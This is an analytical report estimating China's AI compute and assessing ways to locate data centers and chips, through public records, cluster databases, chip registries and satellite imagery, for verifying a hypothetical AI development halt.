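| Chips dedicated to training | 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed base | inference plus training chips | about 558,000 |
| All chips, at 20% fleet utilization | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |
| All chips, at 10% | 558,000 ÷ 10% | 5.6 million |
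| All chips, at 30% | 558,000 ÷ 30% | 1.9 million |

The 55% allows for quiet hours and spare capacity at data centers that are already serving users. The 20% is meant to cover everything else, including chips in transit, new clusters that operators are still setting up, and reserves. Raising this second figure from 20% to 21% lowers the total by about 130,000 H100e, while raising it from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 500,000.

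ChinaTalk's last step, dividing 558,000 by 20%, probably counts some idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. The chips doing work average about 271,000 H100e over the year, with 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, with a range from 0.9 million at 30% to 2.7 million at 10%. The 2.8 million holds only if the 20% is the share of chips that operators have put into service, which would mean that four out of five chips were in a warehouse, awaiting installation or held in reserve.

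### Why token counts don't settle it

Published token counts might replace some of these guesses with data. IDC analyst Lizzie Li puts the Chinese market for business access to models at 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, up from 114 trillion in 2024. At ChinaTalk's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that volume would occupy about 277,000 H100e, more than five times ChinaTalk's estimate for business use.

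China's official count is even higher, at more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026). At the same rate, this would require 7.3 million H100e, nearly four times the official total for that month, so the rate must be far too low for most of these tokens. Chips process a user's text much faster than they generate a reply, they can reuse earlier work when the same text comes up again, and small models need much less arithmetic per token. ChinaTalk's own figures imply a higher rate for casual users. It assigns about 1,000 H100e to 300 million of them, each generating 1,000 tokens a day, which is nearly 16 times the rate for businesses.

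Forecasts from token growth are even less reliable. IDC expected tokens to increase about twentyfold in 2026, to 40,000 trillion for the year. ChinaTalk calculated that China would need about 11 million H100e if inference grew fivefold by the end of 2026, and about 22 million if it grew tenfold. The official total was 2.6 million H100e by September. Compute rented abroad could account for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from developers getting more tokens out of each chip.

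### How busy are the chips?

The ministry's published utilization rate is much higher than ChinaTalk's. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reported an overall rate of 71.4% for "computing facilities nationwide" but did not define it. If the rate were the share of AI capacity doing useful work, China would have had about 1.6 million H100e at work in June 2026, six times ChinaTalk's estimate. Demand grew between the two estimates, but a sixfold difference suggests that the ministry is measuring something else, such as the share of racks that have tenants.

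Evidence from inside the industry is mixed. Tang Daosheng, who runs the cloud business of the Chinese technology company Tencent, told China Securities Journal (2026) that the company had never had quite enough compute and that supply was limiting how many tokens its users consumed. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, less than planned, because it couldn't get enough chips. A company that short of chips is unlikely to leave four fifths of them idle. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) uses data on more than 1,000 Chinese facilities to dispute the common claim that the country's data centers are empty, although a full data center can still contain idle chips.

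By contrast, China Daily quotes officials who want to improve utilization and worry about whether businesses can find and use existing capacity. The two accounts can both be true, because local governments have built AI centers in more than 30 cities, and a small center with weak chips far from its customers may sit idle while Tencent runs short of compute. A national utilization rate therefore depends on how much of the compute is in each group, and nobody has published that breakdown.

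Low utilization would make a halt harder to check. Idle chips serve no users and produce no models, so an analyst who watches demand will miss them. Their owner could switch them on after other sites had closed.

### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's median estimate of this rented compute is 1.03 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million. Its upper limit is based on how much of the about 16 million H100e owned by American cloud companies could be left after American AI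 companies have rented their share.

Because companies can rent chips abroad, a country's demand is not a reliable guide to the number of chips on its soil. ChinaTalk's 271,000 H100e of work could run entirely on 1.03 million rented H100e at only 26% utilization, in which case an analyst could infer nothing from that work about how many chips were in China. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs because of long-distance communication delays. This objection is weak, since most of the traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

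Foreign demand for Chinese models is equally hard to interpret. Many of these models are free to download, so foreign companies can run them on their own hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Their popularity abroad is therefore poor evidence of compute in China. However, DeepSeek serves many foreign users from Chinese servers, and ChinaTalk includes that work in its estimate.

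The rented share is likely to grow. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that puts it at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. For the purposes of a halt, these chips belong in the totals of the countries that host them, because those governments would have to enforce it.

### Comparing the totals

Epoch AI hasn't published a single total for China's compute, but its figures imply one. It describes its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's compute, which suggests a total of about 2 million at the end of 2025. It also describes the nearly 300,000 H100e in publicly alleged smuggling cases as about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made. That implies 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production, and adding the 660,000 smuggled H100e gives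 about 1.8 million.

| Estimate | Date | H100e | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | December 2025 | 1.6 million | AI compute in China |
| Epoch AI, implied | December 2025 | 1.8 to 2 million | Imported, domestic and smuggled chips |
| ChinaTalk supply, without rentals | early 2026 | 1.8 million | Imported, domestic and smuggled chips |
| ChinaTalk supply, with rentals | early 2026 | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | Chips in China plus compute rented abroad |
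| ChinaTalk demand | early 2026 | 2.8 million (1.9 to 5.6 million) | Chinese AI work, wherever it runs |
| Official | September 2026 | 2.6 million | AI compute in China |

The 1.8 and 2.8 million figures differ mostly because only the higher one includes rented compute. The official total for September 2026 covers a later date and excludes chips abroad, so its closeness to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is a coincidence.

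The match between ChinaTalk's two totals is mostly luck. If both methods are sound and the ranges in the table are 90% intervals, the two results would land within 5% of each other only about 9% of the time. A stricter reading of the demand-side method's own utilization rate could also have produced a total of 1.4 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both totals may be wrong in ways that cancel out, and claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

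The agreement for chips inside China is better evidence, though fewer of the estimates are independent than the table suggests. ChinaTalk took its counts of legal imports and Huawei chips from Epoch AI, so those two estimates share most of their inputs. The official total is the real check, because the ministry has access to operators and doesn't have to guess smuggling volumes or factory yields. For the end of 2025, it was 10% to 20% below the supply-side estimates, a small gap given the uncertainty in both. Together, the official and supply-side figures make a total of 500,000 or 5 million H100e in China at that date hard to believe.

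Claims about China's share of world capacity are less useful. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, put it at 21%. If the official 2.2 million H100e of June 2026 were 21% of the world's AI compute, the world total would have been about 10.5 million. That is half of what Epoch AI counted six months earlier, so Wu was probably including ordinary servers.

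None of this rules out a large amount of concealed compute. Adding the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips to its figures for legal and domestic chips gives a total of about 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. The official total could therefore have omitted as much as 1.1 million H100e without contradicting the supply-side evidence.

The Chinese government knows much more than it publishes. According to CGTN, a national monitoring platform was connected to about 72% of the country's intelligent computing capacity in March 2026. That left roughly 520,000 H100e outside it. By September the ministry was announcing nationwide coordinated monitoring. If China took part in a halt, the platform's records could give inspectors a list of sites to start from. Outside analysts have only the totals. For example, TechNode reported that China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips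 each in mid-2026, but didn't name them.

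## Listing sites from public records and databases

Inspectors need the addresses of individual sites, not just national totals, and records are the easiest place to start looking for them. A large data center needs land, permits, electricity, contractors, equipment and staff, and arranging these creates records that outsiders can sometimes read. No single type of record is enough, so analysts match several types by place, owner and date.

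| Record | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report of a listed operator | Owner, spending, sometimes capacity by city | May combine several sites |
| Local government announcement | Site name, district, investors, planned capacity | Often gives the size of the finished project |
| Tender or contract award | Chip or server model, quantity, price, delivery address | Private companies seldom publish them |
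| Environmental or energy approval | Exact plot, backup generators, expected power use | Rarely identifies the chips |
| Research paper | Chip model and number, and evidence that the machine works | Often omits the location |
| Job advertisement | City, sometimes the hardware that staff will maintain | May appear long before the site opens |

Suppose a city announces a 5,000-petaflop/s AI center in a development zone. At 16-bit precision, that is about 5,000 H100e. Six months later, the zone's investment company awards a contract for 200 servers with eight Ascend 910Cs each. Those 1,600 chips equal 1,280 H100e, about a quarter of the announced size. The analyst now has an owner, an address and a first phase of known size, and should list the remaining capacity as planned.

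Local governments have the most reason to exaggerate because they benefit from reporting high capacity. Companies are more likely to stay silent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company may publicize its largest cluster to impress investors, but it gains little from describing the others and may prefer to hide them from competitors. Chinese owners also have to consider how American regulators might respond, especially if they hold smuggled chips.

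Chinese announcements are also hard to convert into chip counts. Many omit the chip model or the numerical precision used for a performance figure. Some give one total for a computing zone with several campuses, and others count server racks, which could hold many kinds of hardware.

### Announced, built or operating

Many announced data centers don't exist yet, and some never will, so analysts look for later documents to find out how far a project got. A construction contract shows that the owner has done more than announce the project, and a completion notice shows that the building exists, though it may be empty. An equipment contract suggests that chips are on the way. The best written evidence of an operating site is something that requires a working machine, such as a benchmark result, a research paper or a customer's account of using it.

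The dates are imprecise even for working sites. Pilz and colleagues usually date a cluster from the first report that it exists. They expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late because owners often delay the announcement, though some announce a cluster before it is available.

### Epoch AI's GPU Clusters database

Epoch AI's GPU Clusters database, originally called AI Supercomputers, is the best-documented public list of such sites worldwide. Pilz and colleagues, who built it for their paper, define a cluster as AI chips on one continuous campus. They include a cluster only if, when it began operating, its rated performance was at least 1% of the largest known cluster's. By March 2025 this threshold was about 2,000 H100e, so the list excludes small installations by design, including any with a few hundred smuggled chips.

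Much of the search for AI clusters was automated. A program ran Google queries such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" for each 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025, and also searched by country. A language model extracted about 2,500 possible clusters from more than 20,000 web pages, and researchers checked them by hand. They added machines from the TOP500 list, dividing each entry's accelerator cores by the cores per chip to get the number of chips, and found others through papers about AI models. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

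Each entry in Epoch AI's dataset of GPU clusters has a status (planned, operating or decommissioned) and a rating of how likely the cluster is to exist in roughly the form described. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that researchers lower this certainty rating when they have to estimate missing details. For example, if they know a site's power capacity but not its chips, they may estimate its performance from the chips it most likely uses. Separate labels mark possible duplicates and systems that may be spread over several campuses.

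Pilz and colleagues filtered out more than two fifths of the entries before analyzing the data.

| Step | Entries |
|---|---|
| Full database | 825 |
| Too small or otherwise outside the definition | −99 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Not clearly on a single campus | −36 |
| Certainty below "likely" | −15 |
| Planned | −113 |
| Left for analysis | 470 |

Duplicates were a much bigger problem than rumors. News reports may name the same cluster after its owner, operator or main tenant. Pilz and colleagues tried to mark an entry as a possible duplicate only if they saw more than a 25% chance that it was one. An analyst who didn't check for duplicates could send inspectors to the same building twice and overstate how much compute had been located.

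### How much the database covers

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the database covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI cluster performance in early 2025. They compared it with estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced, how many the largest companies owned, and how much AI compute China had, and the results varied widely.

| Group | Share in the database |
|---|---|
| H100 and H200 chips | 20% to 37% |
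| A100 chips | 8% to 16% |
| A800 and H800 chips | under 1.5% |
| H20 chips | 0% |
| Meta's chips | 43% |
| ByteDance's chips | 3% |
| Tencent's chips | 0% |
| China's 16-bit performance, end of 2024 | 20% |

Epoch AI puts coverage of the Nvidia chips designed for China (the A800, H800 and H20) at about 2%. The paper's chip counts imply under 0.2%, with 2,000 chips listed out of at least 1.2 million. The difference may come from 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns. Pilz and colleagues recorded these but left them out of the analysis because they couldn't tell whether the chips were all in one place. Including them would raise the share to 2.7%.

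Both figures understate the database's coverage of China because Chinese announcements often give a cluster's performance without naming its chips. A cluster of H20s can therefore be in the database without adding to the H20 count. The listed Chinese systems had a combined 16-bit performance of 146 exaflop/s at the end of 2024, a fifth of the 725 exaflop/s that IDC estimated for the whole country. Coverage in the four previous years was between 10% and 14%.

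The database had located about 148,000 H100e and missed about 585,000. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 159,000 H100e during 2024. If IDC's total left out all of these, the database covered about 17% of China's AI compute. An official who relied on the database to enforce a halt at that time would therefore have missed at least four fifths of that compute, even with the full, private version.

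The database may be better at finding the clusters that developers use to train large models. Pilz and colleagues looked for the clusters behind the 25 largest known Chinese training runs and found candidates for 16. Eight of those candidates were plausible but unconfirmed, and the researchers knew of four others only because someone had described the training run. They matched the remaining four training runs to clusters they had found independently.

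Epoch AI has not published coverage figures more recent than early 2025. It now labels the dataset deprecated and directs readers to its Frontier Data Centers database, which uses satellite images. China has kept building, and the Chinese systems listed at the end of 2024 equal less than 6% of the official national total for September 2026.

### Why the Chinese entries are anonymous

Epoch AI removes names and links from the public entries for China and Hong Kong and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. Pilz and colleagues also withheld their method of finding these clusters. They were trying to protect their sources. After earlier public reports cited Chinese websites, some of the pages lost information or began to serve malware, so publishing an open list could make the next one harder to compile.

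The precaution is reasonable, but it makes the public data much less useful. A cluster listed with 10,000 chips could have from 9,500 to nearly 15,000. Without a name or a link, outsiders can't check the entry against its source or match it to a building. They also can't combine the list with another, because they don't know which sites are on both. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data on request, so a government planning inspections would probably have to start by requesting it.

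### The Strider and SCSP survey

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), surveys only Chinese sites. Strider sells strategic intelligence, and SCSP is an American nonprofit that works to strengthen US competitiveness in AI. Both have an interest in presenting China's construction program as large and threatening. They call it a "state-directed campaign to dominate" AI and urge Washington to respond with equal urgency.

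Strider searched for facilities that Chinese sources describe as intelligent computing or supercomputing centers. It identified 207 with Chinese owners, including one in Indonesia and one in the Philippines. It classified 106 as operational and 101 as announced, and recorded their names, addresses, capacities and owners where it could find them.

The survey puts the combined capacity of these sites at more than 750 exaflop/s, including about 350 at operational sites. At 16-bit precision, 350 exaflop/s would be about 354,000 H100e. That would be more than twice the Chinese compute in Epoch AI's database at around the same time and nearly half of IDC's national total.

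The capacity actually running was probably much lower. Strider classified a site built in phases as operational once the first phase opened, but counted the capacity planned for all phases. Strider and SCSP expect many of the sites to take five to ten years to reach full capacity. Strider also couldn't consistently determine the numerical precision of the performance figures, so its total mixes numbers that aren't comparable. Eight of the operational sites opened between 2010 and 2016, so they were probably built for scientific simulations.

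The survey is also inconsistent about the number of sites with known capacity, which it gives as 170 in one place and 184 in another, while the subtotals add up to 168. Its comparison of 750 exaflop/s with Beijing's target of 105 for 2025 is misleading, since the higher figure includes unbuilt capacity and the target probably uses a different precision. Strider and SCSP acknowledge both problems with the comparison but still present it as a main finding.

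The survey is more useful as a list of sites than as an estimate of compute. One entry is a data center 30 meters under the sea off Hainan, with an announced capacity of 2,000 petaflop/s, or about 2,000 H100e. An analyst looking for large new buildings in satellite images would probably miss it, but its owners publicized it. The survey also provides some evidence that announced projects stall. Owners had announced six of the unfinished sites in 2021 or 2022, and as of early 2025 Strider still had no record of them operating.

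Strider also traced 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers, the kind of organizations that would have to receive a halt order. Adding their parent companies brought the total to 856 organizations, and Strider found that 88 of them had links to the military, the defense industry or entities under US restrictions. Registered army suppliers count as linked, so the figure doesn't show how many sites do military work.

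Strider's list is incomplete even for facilities that their owners advertise. An analyst at a consultancy affiliated with China's industry ministry counted more than 250 AI centers built or under construction by mid-2024, while Strider listed 207 about nine months later. Private clusters are probably harder to find, since a company such as ByteDance has no need to call its data center an intelligent computing center. Commercial databases may be more complete. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi had data on more than 1,000 Chinese facilities. But Pilz and colleagues note that such databases usually don't disclose their sources, so a subscriber can't easily check an entry.

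### Tracking the chips themselves

A registry of chips could also provide a list of sites. The manufacturer would record each chip's serial number, its buyer and the address where the buyer planned to install it, and each later owner would report any sale or move. Grouping the entries by address would produce a list of sites with the number of chips at each.

In the Megaspeed case, comparing serial numbers would have shown which chips were missing from Nvidia's inventory. If an inspector later found one of them in China, the registry would identify its first buyer and the other chips in the same order.

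A registry depends on owners reporting honestly, so it needs a way to check where the chips are. Inspectors can read serial numbers on site, but labels can be copied. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that smugglers fooled auditors with non-working replicas. A stronger check would have each chip sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, which a replica couldn't do.

The same signed message can be used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from a server. The server, at a known location, sends a request and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could confirm this way that a chip is in or near southern Malaysia. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

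A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because it can result from network congestion or a deliberate delay. The method can confirm that an honest owner's chips are where they should be and identify the ones that need an explanation, but it can't find a chip whose owner has disconnected it from the internet, because that chip doesn't reply at all.

### US law and Nvidia's tools in late 2026

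In early December 2026, no US law required location verification for exported chips. License applications specify a location and user, but chips can move after delivery. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require further checks. A House committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November, Congress was considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to its annual defense bill. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defense bill, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet released the text.

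The version of the Chip Security Act that the committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirement might not start until December 2027. The mechanism would not have to be a location check. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies and timed replies to a trusted server as options.

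Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips out of sight before a periodic audit. Rehman also notes that the bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The missing requirement is the more serious weakness for a halt, because officials could have a working check on each chip and still lack the combined list they would need to identify which buildings to visit.

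The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track its chips. The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but its own software supports Foster's account.

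Nvidia released its Fleet Intelligence software in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The software is free and shows owners how many working and faulty chips they have at each site. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reported before the release that the software could estimate which country a chip was in from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Such an estimate could show that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China, but not which building it was in.

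Fleet Intelligence works only if the owner installs it, and a smuggler has no reason to. Nvidia describes the service as opt-in and states that its chips contain no hardware tracking. The service supports only the Hopper generation and its successors, which excludes the A100. Signed proof of a chip's identity works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, so an H20 or H800 can report its status but can't prove its identity.

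The Chip Security Act would do little about chips already in China. Its main requirement would apply when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't cover the roughly 460,000 H100e that China had legally imported by early 2026 unless those chips changed hands. US officials also have little power to enforce it inside China. The smuggled chips, another 452,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's estimate, are even harder to regulate because their sellers avoided the licensing system. The law would be more useful for future shipments to Southeast Asia, where it could make diversion harder and help locate the chips that Chinese companies rent.

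The Chip Security Act covers American exports, and Nvidia's software runs only on Nvidia's hardware, so neither applies to chips made in China. Huawei presumably has records of the serial numbers and delivery addresses for the Ascends it has sold. By ChinaTalk's figures, those chips supply about 700,000 H100e, nearly two fifths of the compute in China. Huawei's records could therefore be used to locate more of that compute than any public list, but only the Chinese government could order the company to hand them over.

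## Finding and measuring data centers in satellite images

Satellites can photograph any building in a country without its government's permission, including data centers missing from public records. Analysts use the images to estimate a known data center's power and compute from the equipment outside it, which works fairly well. They also use them to look for unknown data centers among all the other buildings in a country, but this is much harder and few researchers have tested it.

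### What optical images show

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so their images look like aerial photographs. An image's resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10-meter resolution, and companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell much sharper ones. The table below relies mainly on the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report by an imagery analyst who also contributed to Epoch AI's satellite work.

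| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction site | Cleared land, then a large new roof | 10 m | Any large building project |
| Data hall | Very large building with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouses |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and steel frames | 50 cm | Substations that serve the neighbors |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | 50 cm | Storage containers |
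| Cooling towers | Large blocks with big round fans on top | 50 cm | Towers at factories and big offices |
| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with grids of small fans | under 30 cm | Ordinary air conditioning |

To find AI data centers, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. No single feature identifies an AI data center, but this combination distinguishes a data center from a warehouse or factory. A large hall with only trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse.

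The visible features of data centers vary by country and company. American substations usually stand in the open, but Chinese operators often put them inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Amazon's standard data halls have no obvious fans outside, yet a single hall can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

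Images of a finished building can't show how many chips it contains, which model they are, who rents them or what they are computing. Images taken during construction sometimes help, because the foundations can show how many rows of equipment the owner plans to install.

A sharp image can also show whether a site is running. Many satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a colored smear. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats smears on many fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two of Meta's buildings in Utah are operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* counts another Meta site's compute as zero because only a few fans had smears and construction equipment was still present.

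### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power a data center can use. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers hub, a public database now called the AI data centers hub, uses this limit to estimate compute.

The analyst first identifies the type of cooling, because cooling towers and air-cooled chillers need different formulas. The next step is to count the units and their fans and, for towers, measure the diameter of the fans. Epoch AI converts these measurements into cooling capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two more formulas lead to the number of chips:

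IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute through the towers. That equals 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

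Epoch AI assumes a Google site's total power is at most 1.2 times its IT power, so the cooling overhead should be between 1 and 1.2. With an overhead of 1.1, the building's IT power is about 191 megawatts.

The last step is the least certain because Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips are inside. It infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists four types of Google's own chips and estimates that the whole site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100e. At that ratio, about 840 H100e per megawatt, this building would have about 161,000 H100e.

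### How large the errors are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. An earlier version of Epoch AI's method, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, attributed this uncertainty to fan speed, which an analyst can't measure from a still image. The errors seem smaller in practice, since Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The table applies both margins to the Omaha building as if there were no permit to check against.

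| True value compared with the estimate | Cooling capacity | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 105 MW | 96 MW | 80,000 |
| 1.4 times lower | 150 MW | 137 MW | 115,000 |
| Equal | 211 MW | 191 MW | 161,000 |
| 1.4 times higher | 295 MW | 268 MW | 225,000 |
| Double | 421 MW | 383 MW | 321,000 |

Where Epoch AI had another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that estimate. This comparison favors the model because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data. Errors could be larger at new sites, especially ones with unfamiliar equipment.

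Misidentifying cooling equipment can distort a power estimate more than misjudging fan speed. Epoch AI first applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, but the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The analysts noticed the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake that doubled a modest figure might go unnoticed.

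Epoch AI checks its results against other evidence when it can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. For other sites, it relies on what the owner discloses. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* describes a main hall that looks nearly complete in the images but keeps the site's power at 36 megawatts, the last figure made public.

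The estimates also describe capacity, not use. According to Epoch AI, average power draw at the data centers in its hub is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. An owner may also install cooling for a whole building and then add the chips over several months.

### Measuring a Chinese site

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, a campus in Inner Mongolia. The images show that builders demolished villages to make room for its three zones. Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has up to 286 megawatts of IT power for AI and about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee, which has the most compute of any site in the hub.

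Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts, so 7% of its compute is about 78,000 H100e. Horinger would therefore have about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Huawei's chips need much more electricity for the same computing. An analyst who measured Horinger's power perfectly but assumed it held the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate 336,000 H100e, more than four times the 78,000 estimate.

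Horinger was a relatively easy case because Huawei owns the site and its documents describe the servers. The chips would be harder to guess at a site owned by a Chinese cloud company, which might use Ascends, H20s, smuggled Blackwells or a mixture. Epoch AI's method normally relies on its data on which companies own which chips, but those data treat China as a single owner.

### How much the hub covers

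Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub covered 13 American sites at its launch in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their combined compute at 2.5 million H100e, about 15% of the roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's estimate of the hub's share for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The hub now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

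That is impressive for a public project, but an official who used the hub to enforce a worldwide halt would still miss about half of the compute, with an interval of 20% to 70%.

Coverage of China is probably far lower, since most of the listed sites are in the United States. Horinger's 78,000 H100e is 3% of China's official total of 2.6 million for September 2026. Locating a fifth of that total would take nearly seven sites as large as Horinger. A fifth is the share that Epoch AI's older cluster database covered at the end of 2024.

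Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make its coverage more balanced. But with a few exceptions, it includes only data centers that opened in 2024 or later. China legally imported Nvidia chips equivalent to about 216,000 H100s before November 2023, and many of them probably went into older buildings.

The hub may be more useful for estimating the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its fifth-largest site by IT power (473 megawatts) is in Johor, the Malaysian state where Oracle operates a cluster for ByteDance.

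### Checking what owners announce

Images can also help check owners' claims about a site. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced it in October 2024 as a 100-megawatt facility with 20 data halls.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | What images showed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards |
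| October 2024 | Builders had broken ground; opening due by the third quarter of 2025 | Disturbed earth and an outline of the site |
| April 2025 | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations |
| August 2025 | None cited | Steel in place over much of the site, but bare foundation at the eastern end |
| November 2025 | None cited | Roof well advanced |

The images supported the first announcement but contradicted the claim about steel. The April image was taken 18 days before the press release about steel, so it leaves some room for doubt. The August image is more convincing, because part of the building still had no steel four months after Khazna had declared the steel complete. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Either way, an analyst who relied on Khazna's first schedule would have counted 100 megawatts as operating while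 the building had no finished roof.

The second case was xAI's original Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Images from October 2025 show three substations. The local utility had described one as supplying 8 megawatts and a second as planned for 150, although the second actually supplied 142. The third was about the same size as the second, so the report inferred that it would supply another 150 megawatts, which the utility's plans supported. An estimate based on cooling equipment gave a much wider range for the whole site, about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expectation of 300.

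Images also exposed a violation at Colossus. According to the report, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After a public outcry, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image in October showed 12. The case is a good precedent for checking a halt, since counting equipment outdoors is easier than counting chips indoors. However, the photographs that exposed the violation came from an airplane hired for the purpose, and a foreign government could refuse to allow such a flight.

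### Searching for unknown sites

The analysts in both case studies knew where to look. Epoch AI also usually starts with a clue from a news report, a company statement or another database. After The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large new buildings and recognized the design from an Amazon data center in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data center in Ohio and found others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

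Searching a whole country without clues would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists gives commercial prices of about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of China's 9.6 million square kilometers once would cost about $144 million. An analyst could save most of that by using free Sentinel-2 images to find large construction projects and buying sharper images only of those. This method would miss data centers in existing buildings, and the analyst would still have to examine thousands of factories and warehouses.

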